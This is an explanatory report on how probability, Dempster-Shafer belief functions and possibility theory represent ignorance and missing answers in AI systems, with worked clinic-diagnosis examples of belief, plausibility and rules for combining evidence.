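# Representing ignorance in AI systems with open-world statistics, belief functions and possibility theory

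## What is ignorance, and why might a probability distribution fail to show it?

Uncertainty representation is the branch of statistics and artificial intelligence that studies how to express in numbers what a person or program does not know. The usual tool is a probability distribution, which gives each possible answer a number between 0 and 1 so that the numbers sum to 1. Since the 1950s, statisticians, economists and computer scientists have built other tools for cases where they thought a single distribution left something out. Three families of these tools deal with ignorance. Estimators of unseen outcomes use a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. Dempster-Shafer theory, also called the theory of belief functions, lets evidence support a set of answers without dividing that support among the individual answers. Possibility theory grades each answer by how compatible it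 is with current knowledge.

A small example illustrates the complaint against using a single distribution. Suppose a program reads a patient's symptoms and chooses among flu, cold and pneumonia. Belief-function theorists call this list of diagnoses the frame of discernment, or frame. Denœux (2026), in *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering*, defines a frame as the set of all possible answers to a question that has exactly one correct answer. If the program returns the probabilities (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), at least three situations could have produced them.

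### Three clinics, one output

In one clinic, the developers have records of 30,000 earlier patients with exactly these symptoms, and 10,000 of them had each disease. From these records, the developers can measure the odds about as well as anyone could, and another thousand records would hardly change the estimate.

A second clinic has no records. Someone entered three disease names into its program, which gave each the same starting probability. The real odds among the clinic's patients might be 90 to 5 to 5, and nobody there would know. This report uses the term "unknown odds" for cases like this, where the possible answers are known but their probabilities are not.

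At a third clinic, the patient has whooping cough, but the frame contains only flu, cold and pneumonia. Because the correct answer is missing, any division of probability among those three will be wrong.

The standard terms describe both the measured split and the unknown odds well. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing predicted, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. *Generalisation of Total Uncertainty in AI* (2024) relates the first to what a random sample from the distribution will be, and the second to what the relevant distribution is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) compares asking whether a coin will land heads or tails with asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. The possible answers are the same, and a reader may be equally unsure of both, but a dictionary can settle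 only the question about Swahili.

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to Ian Hacking's 1975 distinction between probability as a stable frequency and probability as a degree of belief. Engineers and risk analysts later used the terms for two parts of total uncertainty, and machine learning researchers adopted them in the 2010s. In the usual explanation, more information can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

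Uncertainty called "irreducible" is irreducible only while the description of the case stays fixed. Unlike the result of a future coin toss, the disease of a patient in the clinic with 30,000 records is already settled. The randomness lies in the population of patients who share her description. If a chest X-ray is added to that description, much of the even split may disappear, although more records of the old sort would not have changed it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make this point with two classes of data points that overlap when described by one feature and separate cleanly when a second is added. Even a die roll, the textbook case of chance, is a physical process that somebody with enough measurements might predict. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) adds that theory guarantees a reduction in epistemic uncertainty only in the limit of infinite data, and then only if the data cover the range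 of inputs and the learning algorithm is flexible enough.

The missing answer fits the vocabulary less well. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a deck of cards of unknown make-up. The chance of drawing the ace of spades is 1/52 if the deck is standard, but this deck may have duplicates, gaps or jokers. Duplicates and gaps change the odds of cards a player already has in mind, while a joker is outside the list of 52. Both count as lack of knowledge, but the player can estimate unknown odds by drawing more cards, whereas accounting for a joker requires adding it to the list.

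The closed-world assumption is that the frame lists every possibility, so the truth must be on it. The weaker open-world assumption allows the truth to lie elsewhere. Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark that current machine learning applications often violate the closed-world assumption, because new classes appear over time or because users submit inputs unlike anything in the training data. Fioretti (2023), in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn’t Play Dice*, makes the same distinction in economic terms, between unknown probabilities of known possibilities and unknown probabilities of unknown possibilities.

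### The same numbers for knowledge and for none

The clinic with 30,000 records and the clinic with none both display (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Dubois and Prade (2013) illustrate the problem with a coin in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, a paper from the era of expert systems that went online only in 2013. One person knows nothing about the coin. Another has tossed it a million times and seen heads and tails equally often. Both would give heads a probability of 1/2. They are equally uncertain about the next toss, even though the first has no evidence about the coin and the second has close to the maximum possible.

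A summary statistic such as Shannon entropy, the common measure of a distribution's spread, does not distinguish the two clinics. Entropy is the sum of −p log p over the answers, so it depends only on the probabilities. The three probabilities are equal in both clinics, which gives each an entropy of log 3, or about 1.58 bits.

The difference between a measured split and unknown odds matters when a clinic can postpone its diagnosis, as it often can. If the split has been measured, the sensible next step is a new kind of test, because the clinic will learn nothing from more cases of the old kind. If the odds are unknown, the clinic needs to collect ordinary records. The two clinics should therefore spend their money differently, but a manager cannot tell from the three displayed numbers which clinic is hers. The difference may not matter if the program must name a disease now. Hüllermeier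 and Waegeman report a common Bayesian argument that an agent forced to choose can ignore where its uncertainty came from.

A model can also be ignorant and still give one answer a high probability, so users don't get even the warning that a flat distribution might provide. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two ImageNet test images that EfficientNet, an image classifier, confidently misclassified. It labelled one "typewriter keyboard" at 83.14% and the other "stone wall" at 87.63%.

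### Indifference depends on the list

The classical justification for the clinic without records choosing thirds is the principle of indifference. If k propositions are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, and there is no reason to favour any of them, the principle assigns each the probability 1/k. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) credits the name to John Maynard Keynes in 1921 and the idea to Jakob Bernoulli, who spoke of "non-sufficient reason".

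The k in that formula is the number of entries on the list. Suppose a doctor points out that pneumonia can be bacterial or viral, and the developers split that entry in two. The frame now has four members, and the probability of flu drops from 1/3 to 1/4, even though nobody has examined a patient.

| Frame | Probability of flu | Probability of pneumonia, all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| flu, cold, pneumonia | 1/3 | 1/3 |
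| flu, cold, bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| flu, anything else | 1/2 | no separate value |

Denœux asks of a similar case why the probability of one answer should depend on how finely someone describes another. He also gives a version for continuous quantities, in which spreading probability evenly gives different results depending on how the quantity is expressed. Suppose we know only that an illness lasts between 2 and 10 days. If we spread probability evenly over the duration, the chance that it lasts more than 5 days is 5/8, or 62.5%. If we instead spread it evenly over the recovery rate (one over the duration, so between 0.1 and 0.5 per day), a duration above 5 days is a rate below 0.2, and the chance of that is 0.1/0.4, or 25%.

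*Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) works through an example from Glenn Shafer, who gave the theory of belief functions its modern form. Scientists with no evidence about whether there is life near the star Sirius give life and no life a probability of 1/2 each. Then someone asks whether Sirius has planets at all. There are now three possible answers, which are life, planets without life, and no planets, and each gets 1/3. The probability of life has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, although the scientists have no new evidence. The problem persists in astronomy, where *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (2026) finds that "apparently sensible" diffuse priors can make the hypothesis of life practically impossible to establish.

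Scientists can settle on one frame for a die, as Dubois and Prade grant, because everybody knows that it has six faces. Builders of diagnostic systems rarely have a frame that everyone agrees on. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, points out that a frame has to be detailed enough to include the distinctions the evidence bears on. If clues suggest an inside job, the detective's list must separate insiders from outsiders. A new type of evidence therefore requires a new frame. Once the clinic buys a test that distinguishes bacterial from viral pneumonia, the system's developers have to split the pneumonia entry.

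Another way out would be to assign a fixed probability, say 1/2, to any proposition about which nothing is known, whatever the frame. Dubois and Prade use a horse race to show that this fails. Suppose someone is equally ignorant about whether horse 4 will win and whether an even-numbered horse will win. Giving both the same probability leaves zero for all the other even-numbered horses. In the clinic, assigning 1/2 to "flu" and 1/2 to "flu or cold" would make a cold impossible.

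A probability distribution can fail to show ignorance because probabilities are additive, meaning that the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their separate probabilities when A and B exclude each other. The probabilities must total one, so lowering the probability of flu means raising that of something else. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast this with a plain set of candidates, where adding a disease weakens the claim without counting against any other disease. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) reports the philosopher John Norton's more general view that a proper representation of ignorance should be non-additive and should stay the same when the question is redescribed, and that a uniform distribution meets neither condition. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) works through the same problem with a uniform prior and with a non-additive prior meant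 to express ignorance, and gets different results. This shows that the two priors are distinct, but it takes further argument to show which result a reasonable person should prefer.

Bayesians have replies. *Entropic Inference* (2012) attributes one such paradox to treating two different descriptions of "complete ignorance" as if they were the same. Manchingal and colleagues favour the alternatives, but concede that hierarchical Bayesian models, which place priors over priors, can represent epistemic uncertainty.

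### When the answer is not on the list

A missing answer causes a different kind of harm, because the probabilities can hide how poorly the listed answers fit the evidence. Suppose the whooping-cough patient's symptoms are rare for every disease on the frame, occurring in 2% of flu cases, 1% of colds and 1% of pneumonias. Starting from equal probabilities, Bayes' rule multiplies each by its percentage and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives 50% flu, 25% cold and 25% pneumonia. A second patient, whose symptoms occur in 80% of flu cases, 40% of colds and 40% of pneumonias, gets the same probabilities. The frame fits the second patient far better than the first, but rescaling has removed the difference. The total before rescaling is much lower for the first patient, so a statistician who kept it would have had a warning.

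Dubois and Prade were not convinced by the obvious fix of adding an entry for "something else", since indifference then gives the new entry a probability of 1/4 merely because it is the fourth item. Fioretti objects more strongly that a catch-all entry is an illusory solution, because it lets an investigator put awkward clues there when they should have made her doubt her list.

### Where the tools came from

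The statistician I. J. Good published the founding paper on unseen species in 1953. He showed how to use a sample of animals to estimate the probability that the next animal belongs to a species not in the sample, and he credited the central idea to Alan Turing. Belief functions began in 1967, when the Harvard statistician Arthur Dempster derived upper and lower probabilities from a mapping that sends each outcome to a set of answers. Shafer recalls that he adopted Dempster's calculus for evidence that need not be statistical, renamed the lower probabilities "degrees of belief", and published the result in 1976 as *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*. In *Positioning belief functions among uncertainty theories*, Dubois credits possibility theory to the economist G. L. S. Shackle in 1961 and then to Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy sets, in 1978. Cuzzolin's timeline in *Uncertainty measures*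 (2021) instead lists possibility theory under Dubois and Prade, with a 1985 book.

This report uses "open-world statistics", which is not an established name for any one field, to mean statistical methods that don't assume every possible outcome has already been observed or listed, mainly Good's estimator and methods derived from it. They estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of all outcomes that have not yet appeared in the sample. At the clinic with 30,000 records, such a method could estimate how likely the next patient is to have a disease that does not appear in those records, but it could not do this at the clinic with no records because it would have no data.

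Belief functions and possibility theory are meant for cases like that clinic's. In a belief function, the developers can put all the weight, which totals 1, on the set {flu, cold, pneumonia} and none on any single disease. Flu then has a belief of 0, because no evidence implies it, and a plausibility of 1, because no evidence counts against it. Splitting pneumonia into two kinds doesn't change either value. If the developers had measured an equal split, they would put 1/3 on each disease, and flu's belief and plausibility would both be 1/3, so a belief function distinguishes the two clinics. In possibility theory, all three diseases start at 1, which means "fully possible". A clear chest X-ray might lower pneumonia to 0.2 while flu and cold stay at 1, since possibilities need not sum to a fixed total.

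## How do belief functions represent and combine incomplete evidence?

The clinic with no records put all its weight on the set {flu, cold, pneumonia}. Most clinics have some evidence, even if it is poor, and can move part of that weight onto smaller sets. Suppose a doctor finds a nurse's note in a patient's file that reads "flu". The doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that the nurse had seen a positive flu test, a 30% chance that the nurse had only ruled out pneumonia and used "flu" to mean "flu or a cold", and a 20% chance that the note belongs in somebody else's file and gives no information about this patient.

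These percentages make up a mass function, written m, which gives each set of answers a number between 0 and 1. The numbers sum to 1, and the empty set gets 0. Any set with a positive number is called a focal set. For the nurse's note, m(flu) = 0.5, m({flu, cold}) = 0.3 and m(frame) = 0.2. The 0.3 belongs to the pair and is not divided between flu and cold, because the nurse's loose wording gives no reason to prefer either.

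Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, gives a similar example of a murder with three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A short-sighted witness saw a man, but this witness is drunk 20% of the time, so 0.8 goes to the set {Peter, John} and 0.2 to the set of all three suspects. Denœux treats only the meaning of the testimony as a matter of chance, whereas a Bayesian would treat the murderer's identity as if chance had settled it.

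### Belief and plausibility

Two sums turn masses into statements about a set of answers A:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every B that lies wholly inside A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over every B that shares at least one answer with A

Bel(A), the belief in A, is the total mass on focal sets that imply A. Pl(A), the plausibility of A, is the total mass on focal sets compatible with A. In the flu example, only 0.5 of the mass is assigned to flu alone, but all three focal sets contain flu, so its belief is 0.5 and its plausibility is 1.0.

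| Set of answers | Mass | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| flu | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| cold | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| pneumonia | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| flu or cold | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| flu or pneumonia | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| cold or pneumonia | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| whole frame | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Plausibility is defined from belief by Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A). The belief in "flu or pneumonia" is 0.5, so the plausibility of a cold is also 0.5. Belief in flu is 0.5 and belief in its opposite, "cold or pneumonia", is 0. The remaining 0.5 is mass that the doctor has not committed to either side. A probability distribution cannot leave mass uncommitted in this way, because the probabilities of flu and its opposite must sum to 1.

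Denœux interprets Bel(flu) = 0.5 as the probability that the evidence implies flu, rather than as a lower limit on how often such patients have flu. He does not treat the interval from 0.5 to 1.0 as bounds on a true but unknown probability of flu. He shows that the probability distributions lying between belief and plausibility form a well-defined set, but he calls the connection purely formal. Critics of this distinction include Judea Pearl, who insists in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* that what people measure is the probability of truth.

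Anyone who knows the belief in every set can work back to the masses, using a formula from combinatorics called Möbius inversion:

m(A) = the sum, over every B inside A, of (−1)^(|A| − |B|) × Bel(B)

Here |A| is the number of answers in A. The formula takes the belief in A, subtracts whatever A's smaller subsets already account for, and adds back anything subtracted twice. For the pair {flu, cold} this gives 0.8 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.3. For the whole frame, it subtracts the beliefs in the three pairs from the belief in the frame and adds back the beliefs in the three single diseases, which gives 1 − (0.8 + 0.5 + 0) + (0.5 + 0 + 0) = 0.2.

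We can also use the inversion to check whether a set of numbers is a belief function. Suppose somebody proposes a belief of 0.5 in flu, 0.3 in a cold and 0.6 in "flu or cold". The mass on the pair would have to be 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.2. Masses cannot be negative, so these numbers are not a belief function, even though each is between 0 and 1.

### Total ignorance, and evidence against an answer

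Belief-function theorists call a mass function vacuous if it assigns mass 1 to the whole frame, as the clinic with no records did. Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, argues that only a vacuous mass function can express total ignorance. In his example, three sheets of paper, labelled A, B and C, each have a proposition written on them. Exactly one is true, and you cannot read any of them. By symmetry, you believe each to the same degree, α. Smets adds that you have no more reason to believe "A or B" than to believe C, so "A or B" also gets α. But the belief in "A or B" must be at least the belief in A plus the belief in B. So α is at least 2α, which means α must be zero.

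A Bayesian would probably object to the step where Smets gives "A or B" the same degree as C, because two sheets out of three looks like a good reason to favour "A or B". The argument works for people who already refuse to treat a count of possibilities as evidence, but it gives others little reason to agree.

Smets also gives a simple example of how the two approaches can differ. A witness whom you consider 70% reliable testifies that a killer is male. If you began with even odds on the killer's sex, probability theory gives a 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 probability that the killer is male. The belief function gives "male" a belief of 0.7 and a plausibility of 1. Smets regards the extra 0.15 as irrelevant, because nobody drew the killer at random from a population that is half male. That seems right for a court, but less obviously so for someone who has to place a bet.

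Evidence against an answer counts as evidence for the set of all other answers in the frame. In *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, Gordon and Shortliffe consider a patient with jaundice whose illness may be hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones or pancreatic cancer. Evidence against hepatitis of degree 0.7 puts 0.7 on {cirrhosis, gallstones, pancreatic cancer} and 0.3 on the whole frame. They were considering the theory for MYCIN, an early expert system whose own scoring method lacked a firm mathematical basis.

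### Dempster's rule, step by step

Now suppose a pharmacist phones the clinic to report that the patient has a cold. The doctor thinks there is a 40% chance that the pharmacist has the right patient in mind and knows what she is talking about. Otherwise the call is not evidence for or against any illness. So the call has masses m(cold) = 0.4 and m(frame) = 0.6.

Dempster's rule combines two such sources by pairing each possible meaning of one with each possible meaning of the other. If the note means "flu or cold" and the call means "cold", together they mean "cold", the only answer in both sets. The rule gives this intersection the product of the two masses, 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

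| | Call means "cold" (0.4) | Call means nothing (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Note means "flu" (0.5) | no answer left, 0.20 | flu, 0.30 |
| Note means "flu or cold" (0.3) | cold, 0.12 | flu or cold, 0.18 |
| Note means nothing (0.2) | cold, 0.08 | whole frame, 0.12 |

One cell is impossible. The note cannot mean flu while the call means cold, if both are accurate and the patient has one disease. The 0.20 in that cell is the conflict, which Denœux writes as κ. Dempster's rule discards it and divides every other product by 1 − κ, here 0.8:

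- flu: 0.30 / 0.8 = 0.375
- cold: (0.12 + 0.08) / 0.8 = 0.25
- flu or cold: 0.18 / 0.8 = 0.225
- whole frame: 0.12 / 0.8 = 0.15

The combined mass of a non-empty set A is the sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs B and C whose intersection is A, divided by 1 − κ. Flu now has a belief of 0.375 and a plausibility of 0.75. A cold has 0.25 and 0.625, and pneumonia has 0 and 0.15.

Dividing by 0.8 is ordinary conditional probability applied to meanings. The doctor has learned that one combination of meanings did not occur, so she rescales the probabilities of the rest. Oddly, as Denœux points out, the note and the call were independent at the start but no longer are. If the doctor later confirms that the pharmacist had the right patient and knew the diagnosis, she can conclude that the nurse had not seen an accurate positive flu test.

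The order of combination makes no difference, and a vacuous source changes nothing. A special case is evidence that is certain, such as a reliable test that rules out flu. The test puts mass 1 on {cold, pneumonia}. Combining it with the nurse's note alone turns the note's 0.5 on flu into conflict, moves its 0.3 on {flu, cold} to cold, and moves its 0.2 on the frame to {cold, pneumonia}. Dividing by the remaining mass of 0.5 gives 0.6 on cold and 0.4 on {cold, pneumonia}. Smets named the "transferable belief model" after this movement of mass. When all the mass is on single answers, the same steps give the usual Bayesian rule for conditioning on a fact.

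Gordon and Shortliffe combine three observations about a patient with jaundice. The first supports {hepatitis, cirrhosis} to degree 0.6, and the second counts against hepatitis to degree 0.7. Together they give hepatitis a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.30. The third supports hepatitis to degree 0.8. It conflicts with the first two to degree 0.56, so Dempster's rule discards more than half of the combined mass. Hepatitis ends with a belief of 0.545 and a plausibility of about 0.68.

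### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection concerns cases where nearly all the products are conflict. According to *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example*, a tutorial for users of a belief-function software package, Lotfi Zadeh's criticism in a 1984 book review set off a long series of articles on conflicting evidence. In his example, one doctor assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while a second doctor assigns the same patient 0.99 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour.

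Meningitis and concussion exclude each other, so the product of their masses, 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, counts as conflict. Each doctor's preferred diagnosis also conflicts with the other doctor's 0.01 for a tumour, which adds 0.0099 twice and brings the total conflict to 0.9999. The only product without conflict is the one for a tumour, 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule divides this by 1 − 0.9999, which gives the tumour a mass of 1 even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

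Defenders of the rule can reply that ordinary probability gives the same answer. Each doctor assigns mass only to single diseases, which amounts to giving a probability distribution. A Bayesian who starts with equal probabilities and treats the doctors' findings as independent given the disease multiplies the two distributions and rescales. For meningitis, tumour and concussion, in that order, (0.99, 0.01, 0) times (0, 0.01, 0.99) is (0, 0.0001, 0), which rescales to certainty for the tumour. The example is therefore no reason to prefer probability to belief functions, though it might disappoint someone who hoped a theory built for ignorance would do better.

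The problem comes from the two zeros. The doctor who favours meningitis gives concussion a plausibility of 0, which means it is impossible, and the other doctor does the same to meningitis. A tumour is then the only diagnosis that neither doctor has excluded. If each doctor moves one percentage point from the favoured disease to the excluded one, the values for meningitis, tumour and concussion become (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). Combining them gives about 0.005 for a tumour and about 0.497 each for meningitis and concussion.

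False certainty can arise even when conflict is low. If both doctors give a tumour 0.99, but one assigns the last 0.01 to meningitis and the other assigns it to concussion, the conflict is only 0.0199. The tumour still gets a combined mass of exactly 1, as before, because each doctor has ruled out the other's alternative. Few people would notice, because they expected a high number anyway.

Doctors who write down 0.99 and 0.01 rarely mean that every other disease is impossible. Discounting is the standard way to say so. To discount a source by 10%, multiply all its masses by 0.9 and add 0.1 to the whole frame. This allows a 10% chance that the source's report means nothing, which is how the nurse's misfiled note entered the calculation. After both doctors have been through this step, meningitis has mass 0.891, tumour 0.009 and the frame 0.1 for one of them, and the other's masses match with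 concussion in place of meningitis. Dempster's rule then gives:

| | No discount | 1% discount | 10% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0 | 0.490 | 0.469 |
| Concussion | 0 | 0.490 | 0.469 |
| Tumour | 1 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Whole frame | 0 | 0.005 | 0.053 |

Discounting by even 1% to allow for error removes the paradox, which is a strong answer to Zadeh's numerical example. But an analyst has to choose the discount, and one who discounts only after seeing a result she dislikes is not following any rule. Analysts should set the discount from the source's track record, before the sources disagree.

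*A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986) describes the theory as a form of database retrieval. Zadeh expected this view to make the theory easier to use in AI.

*On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* goes further, claiming to prove that the theory's foundations contradict themselves. It also charges the rule with a "dictatorial power" that lets it ignore conflict. To illustrate the second charge, suppose one source assigns a mass of 0.6 to flu and 0.4 to {flu, cold}, while another assigns 0.5 to pneumonia, 0.3 to {flu, cold} and 0.2 to the frame. Half of the combined mass falls on conflicting pairs, but after rescaling the result is 0.6 on flu and 0.4 on {flu, cold}, so the second source has no effect.

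This result also comes from ruling out an answer completely. The source whose view prevailed had given pneumonia a plausibility of 0, and discounting that source alone by 10% raises pneumonia to 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. The behaviour therefore looks less like a contradiction in the theory than a severe penalty for overstating evidence. That penalty may be reason enough for engineers to want another rule if their sensors routinely overstate the evidence.

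### Where else can the conflict go?

Dempster's rule loses information when it rescales. A clinic that sees only the final masses cannot tell whether the conflict was 0.02 or 0.9999, just as the rescaled probabilities for the whooping-cough patient did not show how badly the frame fitted. The simplest fix is to report the conflict, κ, with the result. Smets leaves the conflict on the empty set instead of rescaling, so it can also serve as a sign that the true answer is missing from the frame.

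Ronald Yager's rule moves the conflict to the whole frame, on the view that contradictory sources leave us ignorant. Dubois and Prade's rule is more selective. When two focal sets have no answer in common, it assumes that at least one of the sources is right and gives the product to their union. The 0.20 of conflict between the nurse's "flu" and the pharmacist's "cold" then goes to {flu, cold}. A more cautious method, the disjunctive rule, takes the union for every pair of focal sets, including pairs that agree. These are the results for the note and the call:

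| Rule | Flu | Cold | Flu or cold | Whole frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.15 |
| Yager | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Disjunctive | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The first three rows give similar results when conflict is mild, but very different results for Zadeh's patient. Yager's rule puts 0.9999 on the whole frame, so the tumour has a plausibility of 1, although both doctors thought it unlikely. Dubois and Prade's rule puts 0.9801 on {meningitis, concussion}. Meningitis and concussion then each have a plausibility of 0.99, and the tumour has about 0.02, which is close to how most people would summarise the two opinions. *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial that follows Rolf Haenni's 2005 reply to Zadeh, gives nearly the same figures, with 0.99 each for meningitis and concussion and 0.019 for the tumour.

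Under both alternatives, the order of combination starts to matter. Suppose three sources are each completely sure, and one reports flu while the other two report a cold. Under Dubois and Prade's rule, combining flu with a cold gives {flu, cold}, and adding the second report of a cold narrows this to a cold. If we combine the two reports of a cold first, we get a cold, and adding flu widens it to {flu, cold}. Yager's rule has the same defect, except that combining flu with a cold gives the whole frame instead of {flu, cold}. Denœux's remedy for Dubois and Prade's rule is to combine all the sources at once, which is awkward for a system that receives its evidence one piece at a time.

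The disjunctive rule does not depend on the order of the sources and never produces conflict, but each new source can only make the result vaguer. If one source provides no information, the result is vacuous whatever the others provide. For most purposes, Dempster's rule seems the better default, with each source discounted according to its reliability. Dubois and Prade's rule is a sensible choice when there are few sources and at least one is probably wrong.

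### When are two pieces of evidence distinct?

Every rule in the table multiplies the masses of the two sources, which is valid only if the uncertainties behind the sources are independent. Shafer calls this condition having distinct bodies of evidence. If two independent witnesses report the same event, and each is reliable with probability 0.5, the belief in the event is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Shafer traces this formula to Bishop George Hooper in the seventeenth century. If a system treats ten copies of one report as ten independent witnesses, the belief rises to 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.999, even though the other nine copies add no evidence.

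Partial overlap is harder to spot. Suppose the pharmacist had been reading from the same file as the nurse, so that if the note belongs to another patient, the call is worthless too. Each source keeps its own masses, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the note and 0.4 and 0.6 for the call, but the note can no longer be worthless while the call indicates a cold. If the call's 0.4 is split between the note's other two meanings, flu and {flu, cold}, in proportion to their masses, the conflict is 0.25. The combined masses are then 0.333 for flu, 0.20 for a cold, 0.20 for {flu, cold} and 0.267 for the frame. The mass on the frame, which represents complete ignorance, has risen from the 0.15 obtained by treating the sources as independent.

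The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld made this requirement the centre of his case against the theory at a symposium in 1978. In *Statistical Evidence and Belief Functions* (Seidenfeld, 1981), he welcomed belief functions as a way to represent ignorance but thought Dempster's rule a serious defect. His main example has two measuring instruments whose errors may be correlated. Each instrument's errors follow a known normal distribution, and a statistician wants to estimate the correlation. A list of errors from either instrument alone carries no information about the correlation, so each list gives a vacuous belief function, and Dempster's rule combines the two into another vacuous function. The same numbers read as pairs can reveal a great deal about the correlation, but the rule discards the pairing, which holds all the relevant information.

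He also showed that the result can depend on how we divide the data, even when the observations are independent. A bent coin lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.3, and two tosses give one head and one tail. Shafer's 1976 book measures the plausibility of each hypothesis by its likelihood divided by the largest likelihood. If we treat the two tosses as a single result, the likelihood is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under the 0.9 hypothesis and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under the 0.3 hypothesis. The belief in the 0.9 hypothesis is then 0, and the belief in the 0.3 hypothesis is 1 − 0.09/0.21 = 4/7. If we instead build a belief function for each toss and combine them by Dempster's rule, the beliefs are 2/9 in the 0.9 hypothesis and 6/9 in the 0.3 hypothesis.

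Shafer had noticed this himself. He answered that the toss-by-toss method has the advantage of registering the conflict between a head and a tail, and that the ratio of the two plausibilities is 3 to 7 with either method. Seidenfeld objected to the first point because an analyst could keep inventing summaries of the same tosses, such as the share of heads in every third toss or in the first ten, and produce as much conflict as she liked by feeding each to Dempster's rule as new evidence. In *Belief Function Representations of Statistical Evidence*, Walley (1987) later worked out, for finite sets of hypotheses, which ways of turning data into belief functions allow Dempster's rule to combine independent observations, and which make it agree with Bayes' rule. His results apply to statistical data from a known model, so they do not help much with evidence from nurses and pharmacists.

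Seidenfeld asked how anyone can know in such cases that two items of evidence are distinct. A Bayesian can test this formally by checking whether the joint probability equals the product of the separate probabilities, but belief functions have no equivalent test.

Shafer (1981) gives his answer in *Two Theories of Probability*, the symposium paper on which Seidenfeld was commenting. He tries to work out which part of his own house was built first from five items of evidence, including stubs of old rafters in the attic, a flimsy footing under the oak floor and an elderly neighbour's recollection. Combining them gives him a belief of about 0.98 that the section with the concrete floor came first. He admits that treating the items as distinct is "merely a judgment". Another person might suspect that his readings of the footing and the rafters both rest on the same misunderstanding about houses.

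But Shafer argues that Bayesians are no better off in practice. Nobody has a ready-made probability for seeing exactly those rafter stubs, and he had not thought of the question when he climbed into the attic. A Bayesian who wants to use such evidence splits it into items and assumes that they are independent given each hypothesis. This assumption is a judgement of the same kind, and nobody has a prior distribution in their head to test it against.

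Shafer is right that both sides depend on judgement when the evidence is informal. Seidenfeld still has an advantage when someone suspects a dependence, because Bayes' theorem lets them replace the probability of the footing given the hypothesis with its probability given the hypothesis and the rafters. Dempster's rule has no corresponding term, so its user has to change the set-up, for example by adding the shared uncertainty to the frame. In Shafer's burglary example, one clue suggests an inside job and another suggests a tall burglar. If an insider could have reached a stool, the two clues overlap, and the frame has to include whether a stool was available.

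Another way is to specify how likely each combination of the two sources' meanings is, as in the calculation with the shared file. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* generalises Dempster's rule by replacing the product of masses with a joint assignment. The original rule is then the special case of independence. Denœux accepts the approach in principle but finds that people can rarely supply the joint numbers. In his 2021 draft, choosing a suitably uninformative joint assignment when the dependence is unknown was still a research problem. A Bayesian who suspects dependence needs similar numbers.

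### The cost of using sets

A frame with n answers has 2ⁿ subsets. A frame of three diseases has 8, including the empty set, and a frame of 20 has just over a million. The frame for an image classifier with 1,000 classes would have about 10³⁰¹, far more than any computer could store.

Combining two mass functions directly takes time proportional to the number of focal sets in one, times the number in the other, times n. If every subset is focal, that is about n × 2²ⁿ steps. Denœux describes a faster method for when there are many focal sets. It converts each mass function into a commonality function, which gives each set the total mass of all the sets that contain it. Dempster's rule then only requires multiplying the two commonality values for each set and rescaling the results. With a fast algorithm for the conversions, the time falls to about n² × 2ⁿ, which is much less but still exponential.

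Combining many sources can be hard to compute even when each source is simple. Thirty sources with two focal sets each have 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations of focal sets. In 1990 Pekka Orponen proved that computing a combined mass by Dempster's rule is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. No known method solves such problems in a time that stays manageable as they grow.

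The result matters less when a system needs only a ranking, as many do. The combined plausibility of a single answer is the product of its plausibilities under the separate sources, times a constant that is the same for every answer. With many sources, the constant takes the most computation, but it can be left out of a ranking. In the clinic, flu has a plausibility of 1.0 from the note and 0.6 from the call, so its product is 0.6. A cold has 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5, and pneumonia has 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Flu ranks first, and the doctor did not have to combine any sets. Dividing the products by 0.8 gives the plausibilities found earlier, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.15.

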